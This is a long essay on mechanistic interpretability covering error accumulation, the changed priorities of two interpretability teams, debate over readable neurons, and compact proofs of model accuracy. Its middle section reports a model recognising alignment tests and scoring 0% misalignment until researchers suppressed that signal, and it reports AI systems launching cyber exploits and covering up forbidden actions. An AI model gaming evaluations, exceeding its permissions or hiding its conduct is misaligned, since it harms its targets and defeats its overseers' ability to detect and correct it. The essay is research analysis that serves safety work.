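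Agents can therefore do most of the reading, at least for neurons. But 1.6 million good descriptions do not yet explain anything the model does. To explain a single prediction, an agent would have to identify the neurons that mattered for it and describe how they worked together. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons that might involve in 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. The test kept the most active neurons on each token, set the rest to zero, and allowed the loss to rise by 2.9%.

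In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% to 21.5% as the models grew, but the number needed per token rose about twentyfold from the smallest model to the largest. Twenty times as many neurons form about 400 times as many pairs that could interact, though most may not interact.

### Small errors in many descriptions

How much errors accumulate depends on how they are related. Suppose an output adds up the contributions of 10,000 neurons, and the account is off by 0.01 on each. If the errors are unrelated, positive and negative ones mostly cancel, and the total is typically about √10,000 × 0.01 = 1. If they all have the same sign, the total is 100. An error in an early layer also changes what the later layers receive. Those layers may amplify the error or compensate for it, as the backup name movers do in GPT-2 small.

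Replacement networks provide some of the clearest evidence of accumulated error. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated how much worse a language model predicts the next token when one of the best sparse autoencoders of the time is inserted at a single layer. The model usually became as bad as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the compute. Studying circuits of features requires inserting several autoencoders at once, which may make the predictions even worse.

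He thought many people had missed this because papers reported the loss on a linear scale. On that scale, a rise from 1.5 to 2.0 looks no worse than a rise from 4.5 to 5.0, but it corresponds to a much bigger drop in compute. Neel Nanda, who leads the interpretability team at Google DeepMind, replied that this seemed true but that converting loss into compute is difficult, so the estimate is rough. More than a year later, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* still described the approximation error as significant, with "no signs of going away".

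An experiment by Tigges and colleagues, however, is evidence that small changes don't regularly grow into large ones. They set the weakest 92.2% of activations in the mixture-of-experts layers to zero, and the loss rose by only 2.9%, much less than it should have if small changes regularly grew. An account of how the model handles ordinary text can apparently ignore most weak activations. But the 2.9% is an average, which could hide a serious effect on rare inputs. The experiment also left the strong activations unchanged, whereas descriptions in words get them only approximately right. A harder test would replace all the strong activations at once with values predicted from the descriptions.

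Agents could run that test and revise whichever descriptions did worst. Automation can reduce errors this way, but usually by adding detail. Redwood Research, for example, added detail to the induction account to raise its score from 35% to 86%. The amount of detail an accurate account needs depends on the network, and reading faster doesn't reduce it.

### Mechanisms with no short description

Most functions have no short description. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible lists of ten binary inputs, so there are 2¹⁰²⁴ ways to assign a yes or a no to each of them. At eight bits per character, there are fewer than 2⁸⁰¹ texts of up to 100 characters, so at most one function in 2²²³ can have a description that short, whatever language the author uses. But training doesn't pick functions at random, so this argument doesn't show whether the functions that trained networks compute have short descriptions.

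Ayonrinde and Jaburi build on this difference in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*. For them, a system has structure if observations of it can be generated from something shorter, as a pendulum's whole path can be generated from an equation and a starting position. The world contains such regularities, and training data inherits them. A network generalises, or does well on data it has not seen, to the extent that it has captured these regularities. A network trained on randomised data may memorise its examples, but it never learns to generalise. So if a network generalises, it must contain structure that an account could use.

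Ayonrinde and Jaburi's Principle of Explanatory Optimism is a stronger claim, the conjecture that people can understand the algorithms by which networks generalise. They hold that mechanistic interpretability is intractable without it. Their definition of a faithful account helps to show why, since it requires the account to match the network's intermediate activations at each layer as well as its outputs. If people cannot understand the network's algorithm, they cannot understand any account that matches it, and any account they can follow describes a different algorithm. Even if the principle is true, researchers may fail to find the algorithms.

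The weak point is the step from "compressible" to "understandable". Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge that a zip file is shorter than the original document but not obviously easier to understand. They also say that networks often rely on concepts that aren't obvious to people, and one of the two researchers has proposed ways to teach people such concepts. So "understandable" might mean understandable after long study, as with a new branch of mathematics.

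The principle also applies only to algorithms that generalise. Networks can also memorise answers or rely on what the paper calls "bags of faulty heuristics". A list of memorised facts is long but easy to read one item at a time. Faulty heuristics are more worrying, because one of them could easily cause a safety failure.

Researchers have found recognisable algorithms in some small networks, such as those trained on modular arithmetic, but there is little evidence so far on whether large language models contain them too. Agents can search for a short description of a model, but they won't find one if none exists. They might also come to understand an algorithm that no person could. People would then need a way to check the agents' conclusions without understanding the algorithm, which ARC's formal accounts are meant to provide.

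### Two teams change direction

In December 2025, the interpretability team at Google DeepMind announced that it had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer networks completely. It now chooses problems that bear directly on making advanced AI go well, and measures its progress on proxy tasks, which are tests on current models with a clear result. The team gave these reasons for changing when it did:

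- Models have become far more capable, so researchers can now study new questions by experiment.
- The progress of ambitious interpretability, both the team's own and other people's, had been disappointing.
- Most existing techniques struggle with the behaviours that matter today, which involve large models, complex environments, agents and long chains of thought.

The team added that its strongest argument was now that the new approach seemed to have an impact.

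It also explained why near-complete reverse-engineering still felt "far out of reach". It cited superposition, especially across several layers, in addition to the error of sparse autoencoders. Models also depend more than before on sampling, long conversations and tools, which makes the algorithm more complicated. When researchers remove one part of a network, other parts can take over its role, and this self-repair makes intervention tests hard to interpret. Designing networks to be readable showed no sign of becoming cheap enough for the most advanced models. Even so, the team said it could not rule out that ambitious goals would succeed with more time and investment, and it did not want such work to stop. Wiblin's summary of an interview with Nanda is gloomier and describes the most ambitious vision as "probably dead".

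The team's main example of the new approach involves Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5. Its rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing alignment tests had unexpectedly dropped to 0%, because the model had become much better at recognising tests. Anthropic's researchers took a direction associated with being tested and subtracted it from the model's activations, and the rate rose to about 8%. The best direction they found came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did not produce a better one. The researchers did this with a very incomplete understanding of the model.

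This is a strong argument for partial accounts, though it concerns a problem the researchers already suspected. In the discussion under *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, one commenter objected that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world, and argued that asking for results within ten years steers people away from discoveries like theirs. Another replied that the great majority of progress comes from incremental work.

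Anthropic's interpretability team made a similar change, according to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 3, 2026). The team had mainly aimed to understand networks fully by decomposing them into interpretable components. Over the previous year, it had moved towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and towards describing model cognition at other levels of abstraction. Lindsey's main reason is that safety researchers now need interpretability to understand misaligned behaviour, catch it in training and deployment, and anticipate how training will shape a model's alignment.

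People may catch fewer problems by reading what models write. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Claude and other AI systems have also directed cyber exploits at real people and systems, and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Anthropic therefore increasingly needs to investigate the causes of such behaviour and explain them to the public.

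Neither change shows that complete accounts are impossible. DeepMind's change is some evidence that they are difficult, since people who had worked on the problem for years found their progress disappointing. Lindsey's points about monitoring and incidents are about the urgency of other work, and would hold even if researchers were steadily getting closer to full understanding.

### The case that neurons are already readable

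Cammarata argues that the outlook for detailed understanding is much better than he had feared. He co-wrote *Zoom In*, which supplied some of the best-known evidence that neurons are hard to read, and he now thinks that evidence was misread. For example, he now says that the InceptionV1 neuron that responds to both cats and cars detects a V shape common to both. He and Olah had also assumed that when a car detector's signal seemed to spread across dog neurons, later neurons recovered the car from that combination, but he now says none do.

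He blames InceptionV1's messy last layer on its architecture and on weak tools. With newer architectural improvements, and no change in size or training data, he found 99–100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret, compared with almost none before. Smaller versions used coarser categories, such as one neuron for many kinds of car, rather than mixing unrelated things. If this is right in general, researchers can study a network's own neurons instead of a replacement network's, which would remove one source of error, though the descriptions would still be approximate.

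His figures for language models come from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B. In many current models, a neuron's activation is the product of two numbers computed from the same inputs, so it can be strongly negative as well as strongly positive. The audits count these two sides, called poles, separately. He estimates that about 90% of poles have a single main job, though many also have minor uses related to it. Roughly 7% have two related jobs, and he does not yet understand the remaining 2–4%. A neuron with one job on each side counts as two successes, even if the jobs are unrelated. If the two sides of a neuron were independent, a 90% rate for poles would mean that both sides had a single main job in only 81% of neurons.

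Cammarata says the number depends on his choices about how weak an activation still counts and what counts as "one thing". A neuron for Donald Trump also responds weakly to MAGA hats and people connected with him. A neuron for the Titanic often detected that the word "boat" came next, but it seemed to have unrelated functions because the tool used only earlier text. In sets of neurons he examined more closely, counting only strong activations, about 97% were free of arbitrary mixtures, though these samples were small. He doesn't think a single score matters much and included one because early reviewers wanted a rough number.

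The argument depends heavily on what counts as "related". One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata calls this recursive generalisation and counts it as orderly growth. Watching a neuron during training can support that interpretation, but an auditor who is free to look for a connection can probably find one between many pairs of phrases. The 90% figure would be easier to trust if auditors used a fixed rule for what counts as related and also tried it on random mixtures.

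Other work supports a weaker version of the claim. Tigges and colleagues traced which neurons cause a given neuron to fire and which use its output, then grouped these patterns into "modes". Most neurons had a single mode, or one that mattered far more than the others to the model's behaviour, though some had several unrelated meanings. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons contribute to the output and found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled.

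An example from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct shows why it helps to look at outputs. One neuron adds "John" to the output for prompts about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and for prompts about who wrote the fourth Gospel, though the two topics have little in common. An existing automatically generated description of when the neuron fires does not mention John.

The essay also attracted commercial interest. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reported that OpenAI had held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership, and that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. Several researchers were less impressed. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a summary of MIT Technology Review's report, gives three replies:

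- Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch and said that it does not make the underlying problems easier.
- Hilton of ARC wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models, and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture.
- Nanda found the work interesting but not a significant change to the big picture.

Hilton's 0.01% and Cammarata's 90% could both be roughly right. Cammarata counts neuron poles with a recognisable job, while Hilton is talking about a model's workings as a whole, which have no agreed unit of measurement.

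testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, praised Goodfire's research but pointed out that outsiders can't tell whether it applies to commercial models with secret architectures. The same post recalls that one of the field's original aims was to anticipate problems before they appear, including in situations unlike the training data. Descriptions based on a sample of text may say little about those situations.

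### What readable neurons would leave unexplained

The 90% figure covers only MLP neurons, not attention heads, and the best-known account of indirect object identification relies mostly on attention heads. Even among neurons, Cammarata acknowledges that how much combinations matter is still unclear. Shone and Dunlap found that changing a model's answer to a factual question usually requires changing many neurons. Most of those neurons represented related concepts, so the mechanism was readable but spread out.

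Being able to read each part of a network doesn't guarantee a single account of the whole either. Each neuron in the four-neuron network from the previous section does something simple, but a researcher has to look at how the output combines them to see that the network uses two methods at once.

The parts are already useful for some practical purposes. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), the same two researchers chose neurons by what makes them fire and what they contribute. These neurons detected harmful text better than keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They also steered a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods and helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in modified models.

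Rare failures are harder because they can depend on weak relations among many neurons. Suppose 10,000 neurons each push a model towards or away from refusing a dangerous request. Each contribution has a standard deviation of 1, and the model complies if the total falls at least 600 below its average. If the contributions are independent, the total has a standard deviation of √10,000 = 100. A fall of 600 is then six standard deviations, which happens about once in a billion requests if the total is normally distributed.

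Now suppose that every pair of neurons has a correlation of 0.01. The standard deviation of the total becomes

√(10,000 + 10,000 × 9,999 × 0.01) ≈ 1,005,

and the model complies with about 28% of requests. A correlation of 0.01 is far too weak to show up in a description of what either neuron does, so the two models could have the same 10,000 descriptions.

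## Proofs that use knowledge of the mechanism

A proof about a model, unlike a set of neuron descriptions, has to allow for everything that could affect its conclusion, including weak correlations that nobody has described. The obstacle is usually the amount of computation this takes. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) uses mechanistic accounts to reduce that computation, and then judges the accounts by the resulting proofs.

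### From an account to a theorem

Their theorems say that a particular network gives the right answer on at least a certain share of all inputs. Each proof has two parts. One is a program C that takes a network's weights and returns a number. The other is a mathematical argument that this number is never too high:

C(M) ≤ accuracy of M, for every network M of the given design.

Running C on the weights of one trained network then gives a lower bound b for that network. Whoever designs C can use knowledge of the mechanism to choose shortcuts that give a valid bound for any network, but a good one only if the network works as the account describes.

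Gross and colleagues judge a proof by its length and tightness. Length is the amount of arithmetic needed to run C, because the written argument is tiny by comparison. Tightness is b divided by the true accuracy, so 1 is perfect. The brute-force proof runs the network on every input, which gives a tightness of 1 but takes the most arithmetic. The trivial proof shows only that accuracy is at least 0%, which takes no arithmetic and is true of any network.

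Someone can also prove a baseline result without understanding the network, by running it on half the inputs, counting the right answers and assuming that the rest are wrong. For a perfect network, this proves at least 50% accuracy with half the computation of brute force. In *40*, an episode of Filan's podcast on AI safety (Filan, 2025), Gross said the hypothesis behind the work was that understanding lets a proof do better than this baseline. He also said that he and his colleagues had so far written the arguments about C on paper, though a proof assistant, software that checks every logical step, could handle them.

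### A transformer that finds the largest number

The main test case is a transformer with one layer, one attention head, no MLP and 8,320 weights, trained to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. Gross and colleagues trained 151 copies from different random starting points, and the models were right on average on 99.92% of the 64⁴ ≈ 16.8 million possible inputs. Brute force was feasible for at most four numbers. An input of 20 numbers would have about 10³⁶ possibilities.

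The network works in two steps. First, the head gives each number an attention score s and divides its attention in proportion to eˢ. The score rises by about 1.24 when the number goes up by 1, so a number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as a number that is 1 smaller. On the input 50, 12, 47, 3, the head gives 50 about 41 times as much attention as 47, or 98% of the total. Second, the head copies what it attends to. Copying a number raises that number's output score about 22 points above the others on average.

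The last number in the input also affects the output directly, bypassing the head, but only by about 2.5 points. The order of the numbers hardly matters either. Removing the effect of position on attention changed average accuracy from 99.92% to 99.93%. One known gap in the account is that the copying step is unreliable for numbers below about 7, but the largest of four random numbers is that small in only about 0.01% of inputs.

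### Shortening the proof

The first shortcut reduces the number of inputs to check. Take an input with largest number m, last number q and two others, a and b, and pick one wrong answer to compare with the right one. Let c(a) be how strongly copying a favours the right answer over the wrong one, and let d be the direct effect of the last number. If we ignore position, the right answer beats the wrong one whenever

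T(m) + T(a) + T(b) + T(q) > 0, where T(a) = eˢ⁽ᵃ⁾ (c(a) + d).

This sum is the average of T(m) + 2T(a) + T(q) and T(m) + 2T(b) + T(q). So if the network is right on (m, a, a, q) and (m, b, b, q), it must be right on (m, a, b, q) too. For example, if it is right on (50, 12, 12, 3) and (50, 47, 47, 3), we don't need to check (50, 12, 47, 3).

The proof therefore only has to consider inputs with at most three different numbers, and for each of these it assumes the worst possible order. This weakens the bound only slightly because the network barely uses position. With v possible values and K numbers in the input, the computation required by the proof grows as v³K², which is why Gross and colleagues call it the cubic proof. Brute force requires computation exponential in K. The cubic proof gives a bound of 95.3%, and by the paper's estimates, the same amount of computation would be enough to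 run the network on less than 0.01% of the inputs. Gross told Filan that this step takes just one insight, that the network gets its answer by attending to a single number; the proof treats everything else as error.

A sub-cubic proof can't go through every combination of three numbers, so it has to assume the worst more often. Three facts about the mechanism limit the damage:

- Numbers far below the largest get very little attention. The proof can group them together and assume that copying them does as much harm as copying any of them could.
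- The direct effect of the last number is small. The proof can take its worst case once, without pairing every last number with every largest number.
- The attention paid to a number hardly depends on the last number in the input. The 64-by-64 table of attention scores is therefore close to one row repeated 64 times, and the proof can work with that row and a bound on the leftovers.

Taking the worst case of each term separately can make a bound much looser than necessary. Suppose a proof needs the smallest value of f + g, where f = 10y, g = z − 10y, and y and z are each 0 or 1. The true minimum is 0. The separate minimums of f and g are 0 and −10, which add to −10, but reaching both would require y to be 0 and 1 at once. Since g depends mostly on y, moving its average over z, which is ½ − 10y, into the first term gives a better bound. The first term is then always ½, the remainder is at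 least −½, and the bound is 0. This trick raised the sub-cubic bound from 34.9% to 70.2% with about the same amount of computation.

The table gives averages over the 151 networks, with costs rounded to the nearest power of two.

| Proof | Fact about the network it uses | Operations | Accuracy bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | None | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% |
| Cubic | Attention to one number decides the answer, and order hardly matters | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
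| Sub-cubic | Small numbers get little attention, and the last number has little direct effect | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic, simplified attention table | Attention hardly depends on the last number | 2²² | 67.5% |
| Sub-cubic, simplified attention table and direct effect | The direct effect also follows a simple pattern | 2²¹ | 61.0% |
| Sub-cubic, cheapest treatment of attention | Each matrix behind the attention table is simple apart from small leftovers | 2²¹ | 31.6% |

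The proofs in the last three rows give worse bounds and take about the same total computation. They reduce the computation for some parts of the proof, which would matter more in a larger network, but the copying step still takes most of it because the researchers found no efficient way to bound that step. Much of the lost accuracy comes from structureless error, which consists of small leftovers with no known pattern. The proof has to allow for the worst way these could combine. ARC, which funded the work, has also made a heuristic estimate for the same network that comes much closer to the true accuracy.

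Gross and colleagues tried 102 strategies: brute force, the cubic proof and 100 variants of the sub-cubic one. They also tested the method on 604 other networks with various values of K. To check whether a more faithful account gives a tighter bound, they compared the 151 main networks under the same proof strategy. The bounds were tighter for networks whose attention tables were closer to a single repeated row. In the strategy with the clearest trend, this closeness accounted for 41% of the variation in tightness.

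### What happens to a wrong account

A proof, unlike an ablation test, has to allow for the worst values that the unexplained parts of a network could take. If an account is wrong about something important, it leaves a lot unexplained, and the bound falls towards 0%. Somebody has to make a vague account precise before the program can use it. Calling the entire network the circuit would get a perfect score under causal scrubbing, but the proof would be as long as a brute-force proof.

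The earlier network with four hidden neurons, where two incompatible accounts passed the same ablation test, shows the difference. Suppose a proof uses the first account, which keeps one pair of neurons, and assumes only that the other pair contributes either 0 or ½. When the right answer is yes, the first pair contributes ½, so the total is above the threshold of ¼ whatever the second pair adds. When the right answer is no, the first pair contributes 0, but the second might add ½ and push the total over the threshold. The proof can therefore certify only two of the four inputs, a bound of 50%, and a proof based on the second account gives no better bound.

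### Rival accounts of group operations

Two papers gave rival accounts of networks that learn to combine rearrangements. Five objects can be rearranged in 120 ways, and doing one rearrangement after another always has the same effect as a single one of the 120, which the network has to identify. Mathematicians call such a system of operations a group. According to *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), the network represents each rearrangement as a matrix, multiplies the two matrices and converts the product back into a rearrangement. *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023) recreated the set-up precisely but concluded that neurons respond to cosets, which are batches of rearrangements such as all those that move the second object to fourth place.

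Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found gaps in both accounts. The matrix account did not explain how the ReLUs multiply matrices. The coset account left out the biases and was compatible with many choices of weights, some of which would make the network perform badly.

Their own account adds how the neurons work together. Each neuron corresponds to a pair of vectors from a small set that the rearrangements merely shuffle. The smallest such set for five objects has five evenly spaced vectors, so that swapping two objects swaps two vectors, and a complete circuit has a neuron for each of the 25 ordered pairs. Different inputs shuffle the pairs, but the sum over all of them has the same terms in another order. As a result, the right answer wins by the same margin on every input. The proof uses this symmetry:

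1. Build an idealised network that follows the account exactly.
2. Run it on a single input to find the margin between the right answer and the best wrong one.
3. For each input, bound how far the real network's scores can differ from the idealised ones.
4. Count the inputs on which the margin is larger than this difference. The real network must be right on all of them.

Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks on the 14,400 pairs of rearrangements and proved that 45 of them have an accuracy of at least 95%. The proof took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for brute force. This modest gain would grow with the size of the group. The proof they built from the coset account gave a lower bound of 0% on accuracy for every network.

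Their own proof also gave a bound of 0% for about half of the networks. These failures led them to inspect the networks, and they found that many departed from the account, for example by lacking neurons for some of the pairs. Among the 55 networks with no such departure, the average bound was 91.7%.

*Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* reported several intervention tests of the coset account, none of which exposed its gaps. Wu and colleagues then ran the same tests on a network for which the account cannot be true, and the results still did not count against it. This is good evidence that a proof can catch errors that ablation misses.

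However, a bound of 0% doesn't refute an account. The two earlier studies' findings about individual neurons were true of every network Wu and colleagues examined. The studies mainly lacked a description of how the neurons combine. The bound also depends on how researchers turn an account into a program, and there is no fixed procedure for doing so. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their program for the coset account may have been more pessimistic than necessary. Such choices can do less harm here than in an ablation study, because a poorly designed program can make a good account look bad but can't, if its proof is valid, certify an accuracy that the network doesn't have.

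### Modular addition

The largest-number network has no MLP. In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) analyzed an MLP with 512 neurons in a one-layer transformer that adds modulo 59. This works like adding hours on a 59-hour clock, so 40 + 30 gives 11.

Earlier researchers had explained most of this network. It represents the number a as a point on a circle at angle ka, for a few values of k. Averaging the points for a and b gives a point at angle k(a + b)/2, and the MLP doubles this angle. The network then gives each candidate answer c a score that is highest when c = a + b modulo 59. But the researchers had confirmed the doubling only by running every input through the MLP, and had not explained how the MLP does it.

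Yip and colleagues found that the MLP approximates an integral. Each neuron has its own angle φ. It computes roughly ReLU(cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)), and its output weight for candidate c is roughly cos(kc + 2φ). The neurons' angles are spread fairly evenly around the circle, so adding up their contributions is like measuring the area under a curve with narrow rectangles:

∫ ReLU(cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)) cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(k(a + b − c)),

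where φ runs once around the circle. The right-hand side is largest when c is the right answer.

A program can bound the error of the rectangles using only their widths and positions and the greatest steepness of the curve, without running any of the 59² = 3,481 inputs. For the main network, it proved that the error is at most 48–70% of the integral's typical size, depending on k. The true error is 3–5%. Yip and colleagues say the bound is loose because they don't fully understand the integration. The errors partly cancel where the rectangles cover too much in one place and too little in the next, but the researchers don't know how to calculate by how much without a lot of computation. The result is also narrower than the ones for the other two tasks, because it bounds the error of one step and not the accuracy of the whole network.

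The work also uncovered a mistake in the earlier account of this type of network. In that account, the scores shrink towards zero for certain pairs a and b, which makes the right answer hard to pick out. The actual scores better fit a formula without this weakness. Yip and colleagues traced the discrepancy to a second, weaker response in each neuron at twice its main frequency, which makes the right answer easier to pick out on just those pairs.

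They trained 150 more networks to see how general the account was. In 100 of the 151, every neuron had the same main frequency in its input and output weights, as the account requires. In those 100 networks, the integration was accurate for 82% of network-frequency pairs, and the median bound on the error was 40%, compared with 85% for a naive bound.

### Does a shorter proof mean better understanding?

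A proof's length means little without considering how tight its bound is, because the shortest proof is the trivial one. It is more plausible that, of two proofs with equally tight bounds, the shorter reflects a better understanding of the network. Alignment Research Center thinks this fits a common intuition in mathematics that shorter proofs offer more insight. *Evaluating Explanations*, which Jaburi also co-wrote, measures an explanation's simplicity by how much work it takes to check.

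Gross and colleagues tried to measure the connection by counting how many numbers someone would still have to look up to describe the network's behaviour, given the facts used in the proof. Brute force leaves 2³⁰ numbers, one for each possible output on each input. The cubic proof leaves about 2¹⁴, and the sub-cubic proofs leave 2¹² or 2¹³. This fits the claim, but a proof with fewer numbers to look up will need less arithmetic, so part of the correlation comes from how the measure is defined.

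The steps where researchers got stuck are better evidence. Gross and colleagues could not reduce the computation their proof needed for the copying step, and they also had no detailed account of how the weights perform that step. Gross told Filan that whenever he hit a bottleneck in shortening a proof, he found something he had wrongly thought he understood. It seems hard to write a short proof with a tight bound without finding real structure in the network.

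A short proof may still not help a reader understand the network, because its length reflects only the work of checking it, not of finding it. Multiplying two primes quickly confirms that they are the factors of a large number, but doesn't explain why the number has those factors. Similarly, a proof about a network could contain millions of numbers from an automated search that make the bound easy to check, even if nobody knows what they mean.

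Gross estimates that essentially all of the work in the proofs for the largest-number and group networks deals with "annoying error terms", and he described the arithmetic as fiddly and somewhat lacking in insight. He and his colleagues also acknowledge that their proofs about the largest-number network led to no qualitatively new insights. A bound can also improve because of a better proof technique. The averaging trick, for example, doubled the bound without requiring more computation. A short, tight proof therefore shows that someone, or some search program, has found real structure in the network. That would be enough for ARC's purposes, but not for someone who hopes to understand the network by reading the proof.

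### Beyond toy tasks

All the informative bounds described so far are for single-layer networks on tasks with an exact mathematical definition. Researchers have started to work out what a proof for a language model would look like. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) outlines one based on a crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder that reads the activations of several layers at once. The proof first treats the crosscoder's copy of the activations as exact, then bounds how far the real activations can diverge from that copy between one layer and the next.

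Bounding this separately for every passage of text would take no less computation than running the model. The proof instead handles the crosscoder's features separately and adds a term for how much they interact inside MLP neurons. If the proof calculates these interactions for pairs of features, the amount of computation depends on the square of the number of features, not on the size of the data set. Researchers can also calculate the interaction term without completing the proof, to find the neurons where treating features separately is least accurate.

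That may be its main use for now. When the project began in 2025, Gross expected that its bounds would almost certainly be vacuous unless the crosscoder had nearly as many features as there were data points. *Evaluating Explanations* also describes getting informative bounds for much larger models, where superposition adds more noise, as an open problem. Other teams have aimed for narrower claims. *BlockCert* (2025) proposes certificates for individual blocks of a transformer. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) uses a modified model the size of GPT-2 and verifies, over 1,280 prompts, a three-connection circuit that closes quotation marks.

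Gross doesn't expect proofs about language models as deployed today to be more compact than brute force with a few near-identical inputs merged. He thinks compact proofs are more likely where the stakes are high enough for developers to retrain a model until it matches the part of its mechanism that researchers understand.

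## Why proofs weaken as networks grow, and what narrower guarantees offer

When Gross and colleagues published their compact proofs in June 2024, Alignment Research Center praised the work but called provable guarantees for large networks "unworkable as a long-term goal". It attributed the problem to structureless error, the leftovers that a proof has to bound even when they play no part in the mechanism. Assuming that these leftovers combine as harmfully as possible gives a weak bound, especially in a large network. Ruling that out requires proving that they contain no harmful pattern, and such proofs are very hard to find.

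The main reply is to prove less, by making claims about fewer inputs or about only one part of a network.

### Worst-case and typical error

Suppose a network's mechanism puts the right answer 20 points ahead of the nearest wrong one, and 10,000 leftover terms, each between −0.01 and 0.01, also affect the lead. As with the errors in 10,000 neuron descriptions, if the signs are random, the terms typically add up to about 1, too little to change the answer, and the chance that they add up to even 10 is less than one in 10²¹. But if every term reduces the lead, together they can reduce it by as much as 100, which would reverse the answer. A proof that uses only the sizes of the terms has to allow for that case, so it can't certify the answer.

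Calculating the terms and adding them up would give the answer for one input. But the terms change with the input, so we would have to repeat the calculation for every input, which is brute force.

The problem gets worse as the number of terms grows. For N terms like these, the worst case is 0.01N and the typical total is about 0.01√N, so the worst case is √N times the typical total, or 100 times for 10,000 terms and 1,000 times for a million. Leftovers can also come from pairs of neurons, and a layer of 1,000 neurons has almost 500,000 pairs.

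Slack in one layer also feeds into the next. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) gives a small example. Let x₁ and x₂ each lie between −1 and 1, and let a layer compute y₁ = x₁ + x₂ and y₂ = x₁ − x₂. Both results lie between −2 and 2. If the next layer adds them, the sum is 2x₁, which also lies between −2 and 2. But a proof that keeps only the two ranges has to allow for y₁ and y₂ both being 2, which can't happen, so it gets a range of −4 to 4. Applying the same layer 20 times multiplies each input by 1,024, while the calculated ranges grow by a factor of about a million.

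They found the same kind of growth in experiments on networks that recognize handwritten digits. To save memory, they replaced some of the better bounds in a verification program with plain ranges. This loosened the final bounds by up to 5.6 in a four-layer network and by up to 792 in a six-layer one. Gross and colleagues also named compounding structureless errors as a key obstacle to compact proofs, and suggested settling for guarantees about the typical case.

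But leftovers don't have to be this large. If each of the 10,000 terms were at most 0.001 in size, the worst case would be 10, and the proof would succeed even if the signs were unknown. ARC's argument is therefore strongest for networks trained in the ordinary way. A developer might avoid the problem by training a network to have smaller leftovers, if the network still works well.

### Proving that there is no pattern

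A proof could use a total close to 1 instead of 100 if it also showed that the signs don't line up on any input. ARC objects that a lack of structure is hard to prove, even when hardly anyone doubts it. The examples it gave in 2024 include two famous claims that mathematicians considered too hard to prove at the time.

The first is that π is normal, which means that every string of digits appears in it as often as in a random sequence. The digit 7 should make up a tenth of all digits, and 77 a hundredth of all neighbouring pairs. The second is the Collatz conjecture, that you always reach 1 if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add 1 when it is odd. Starting from 6, for example, you get 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1.

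A simple argument from chance supports both claims. Nothing in the definition of π seems to favour any digit. In the Collatz process, if even and odd numbers come up as randomly as heads and tails in coin flips, two halvings follow each tripling on average, so the numbers tend to shrink by about a quarter from one odd number to the next. But a proof also has to rule out even one exception, a number that grows forever or gets stuck in a loop. ARC gives similar examples from computer science and physics, such as cryptographic hash functions, which scramble data so thoroughly that the result looks random.

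The objection would stand even if these problems were solved. A proof that π is normal would settle the behaviour of one number, probably by using something special about it, and would not show that the leftovers in a particular trained network are harmless. ARC also points out that natural generalisations of the Collatz conjecture are undecidable, so no algorithm can settle all of them.

The comparison exaggerates the difficulty in one way. π has infinitely many digits and the Collatz conjecture covers infinitely many numbers, but a network that reads a limited amount of text has only finitely many possible inputs. Any true claim about its accuracy therefore has a proof, if only by checking every input. The difficulty depends on how long the shortest useful proof is.

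### What AI provers change

AI systems have become much better at mathematics since 2024, so finding a proof is less of an obstacle than it was. AI agents could look for arguments like those of Gross and colleagues in many networks at once and have a proof assistant check the results. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, already used AI tools to formalise their proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

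But a prover can't find a short proof if none exists. If the shortest proof of a useful bound takes 10⁴⁰ steps, no prover can write it out and no computer can check it.

Theory gives reason to expect some proofs to be extremely long. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) considers verifiers that can run a model but can't look inside it. In the worst case, such a verifier has to run the model about once for every possible input. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, which gives about 10⁴⁷ possible texts of ten tokens. This is a good reason for a proof to use the model's internals, as mechanistic proofs do.

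Looking inside doesn't always help, though. For ReLU networks, deciding whether any input in a region breaks a given claim is NP-complete, as Vorobyov and Ilyushin note, which makes it as hard as any problem whose solutions are quick to check. A bad input is quick to check, but if NP and coNP are different, as most complexity theorists believe, no polynomial in the size of the network limits how long the shortest proof that there are none can be.

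These results are about worst cases, including networks deliberately built to be difficult. Trained networks may have much shorter proofs, and better provers may find them, perhaps through more shortcuts like the averaging trick for the largest-number network.

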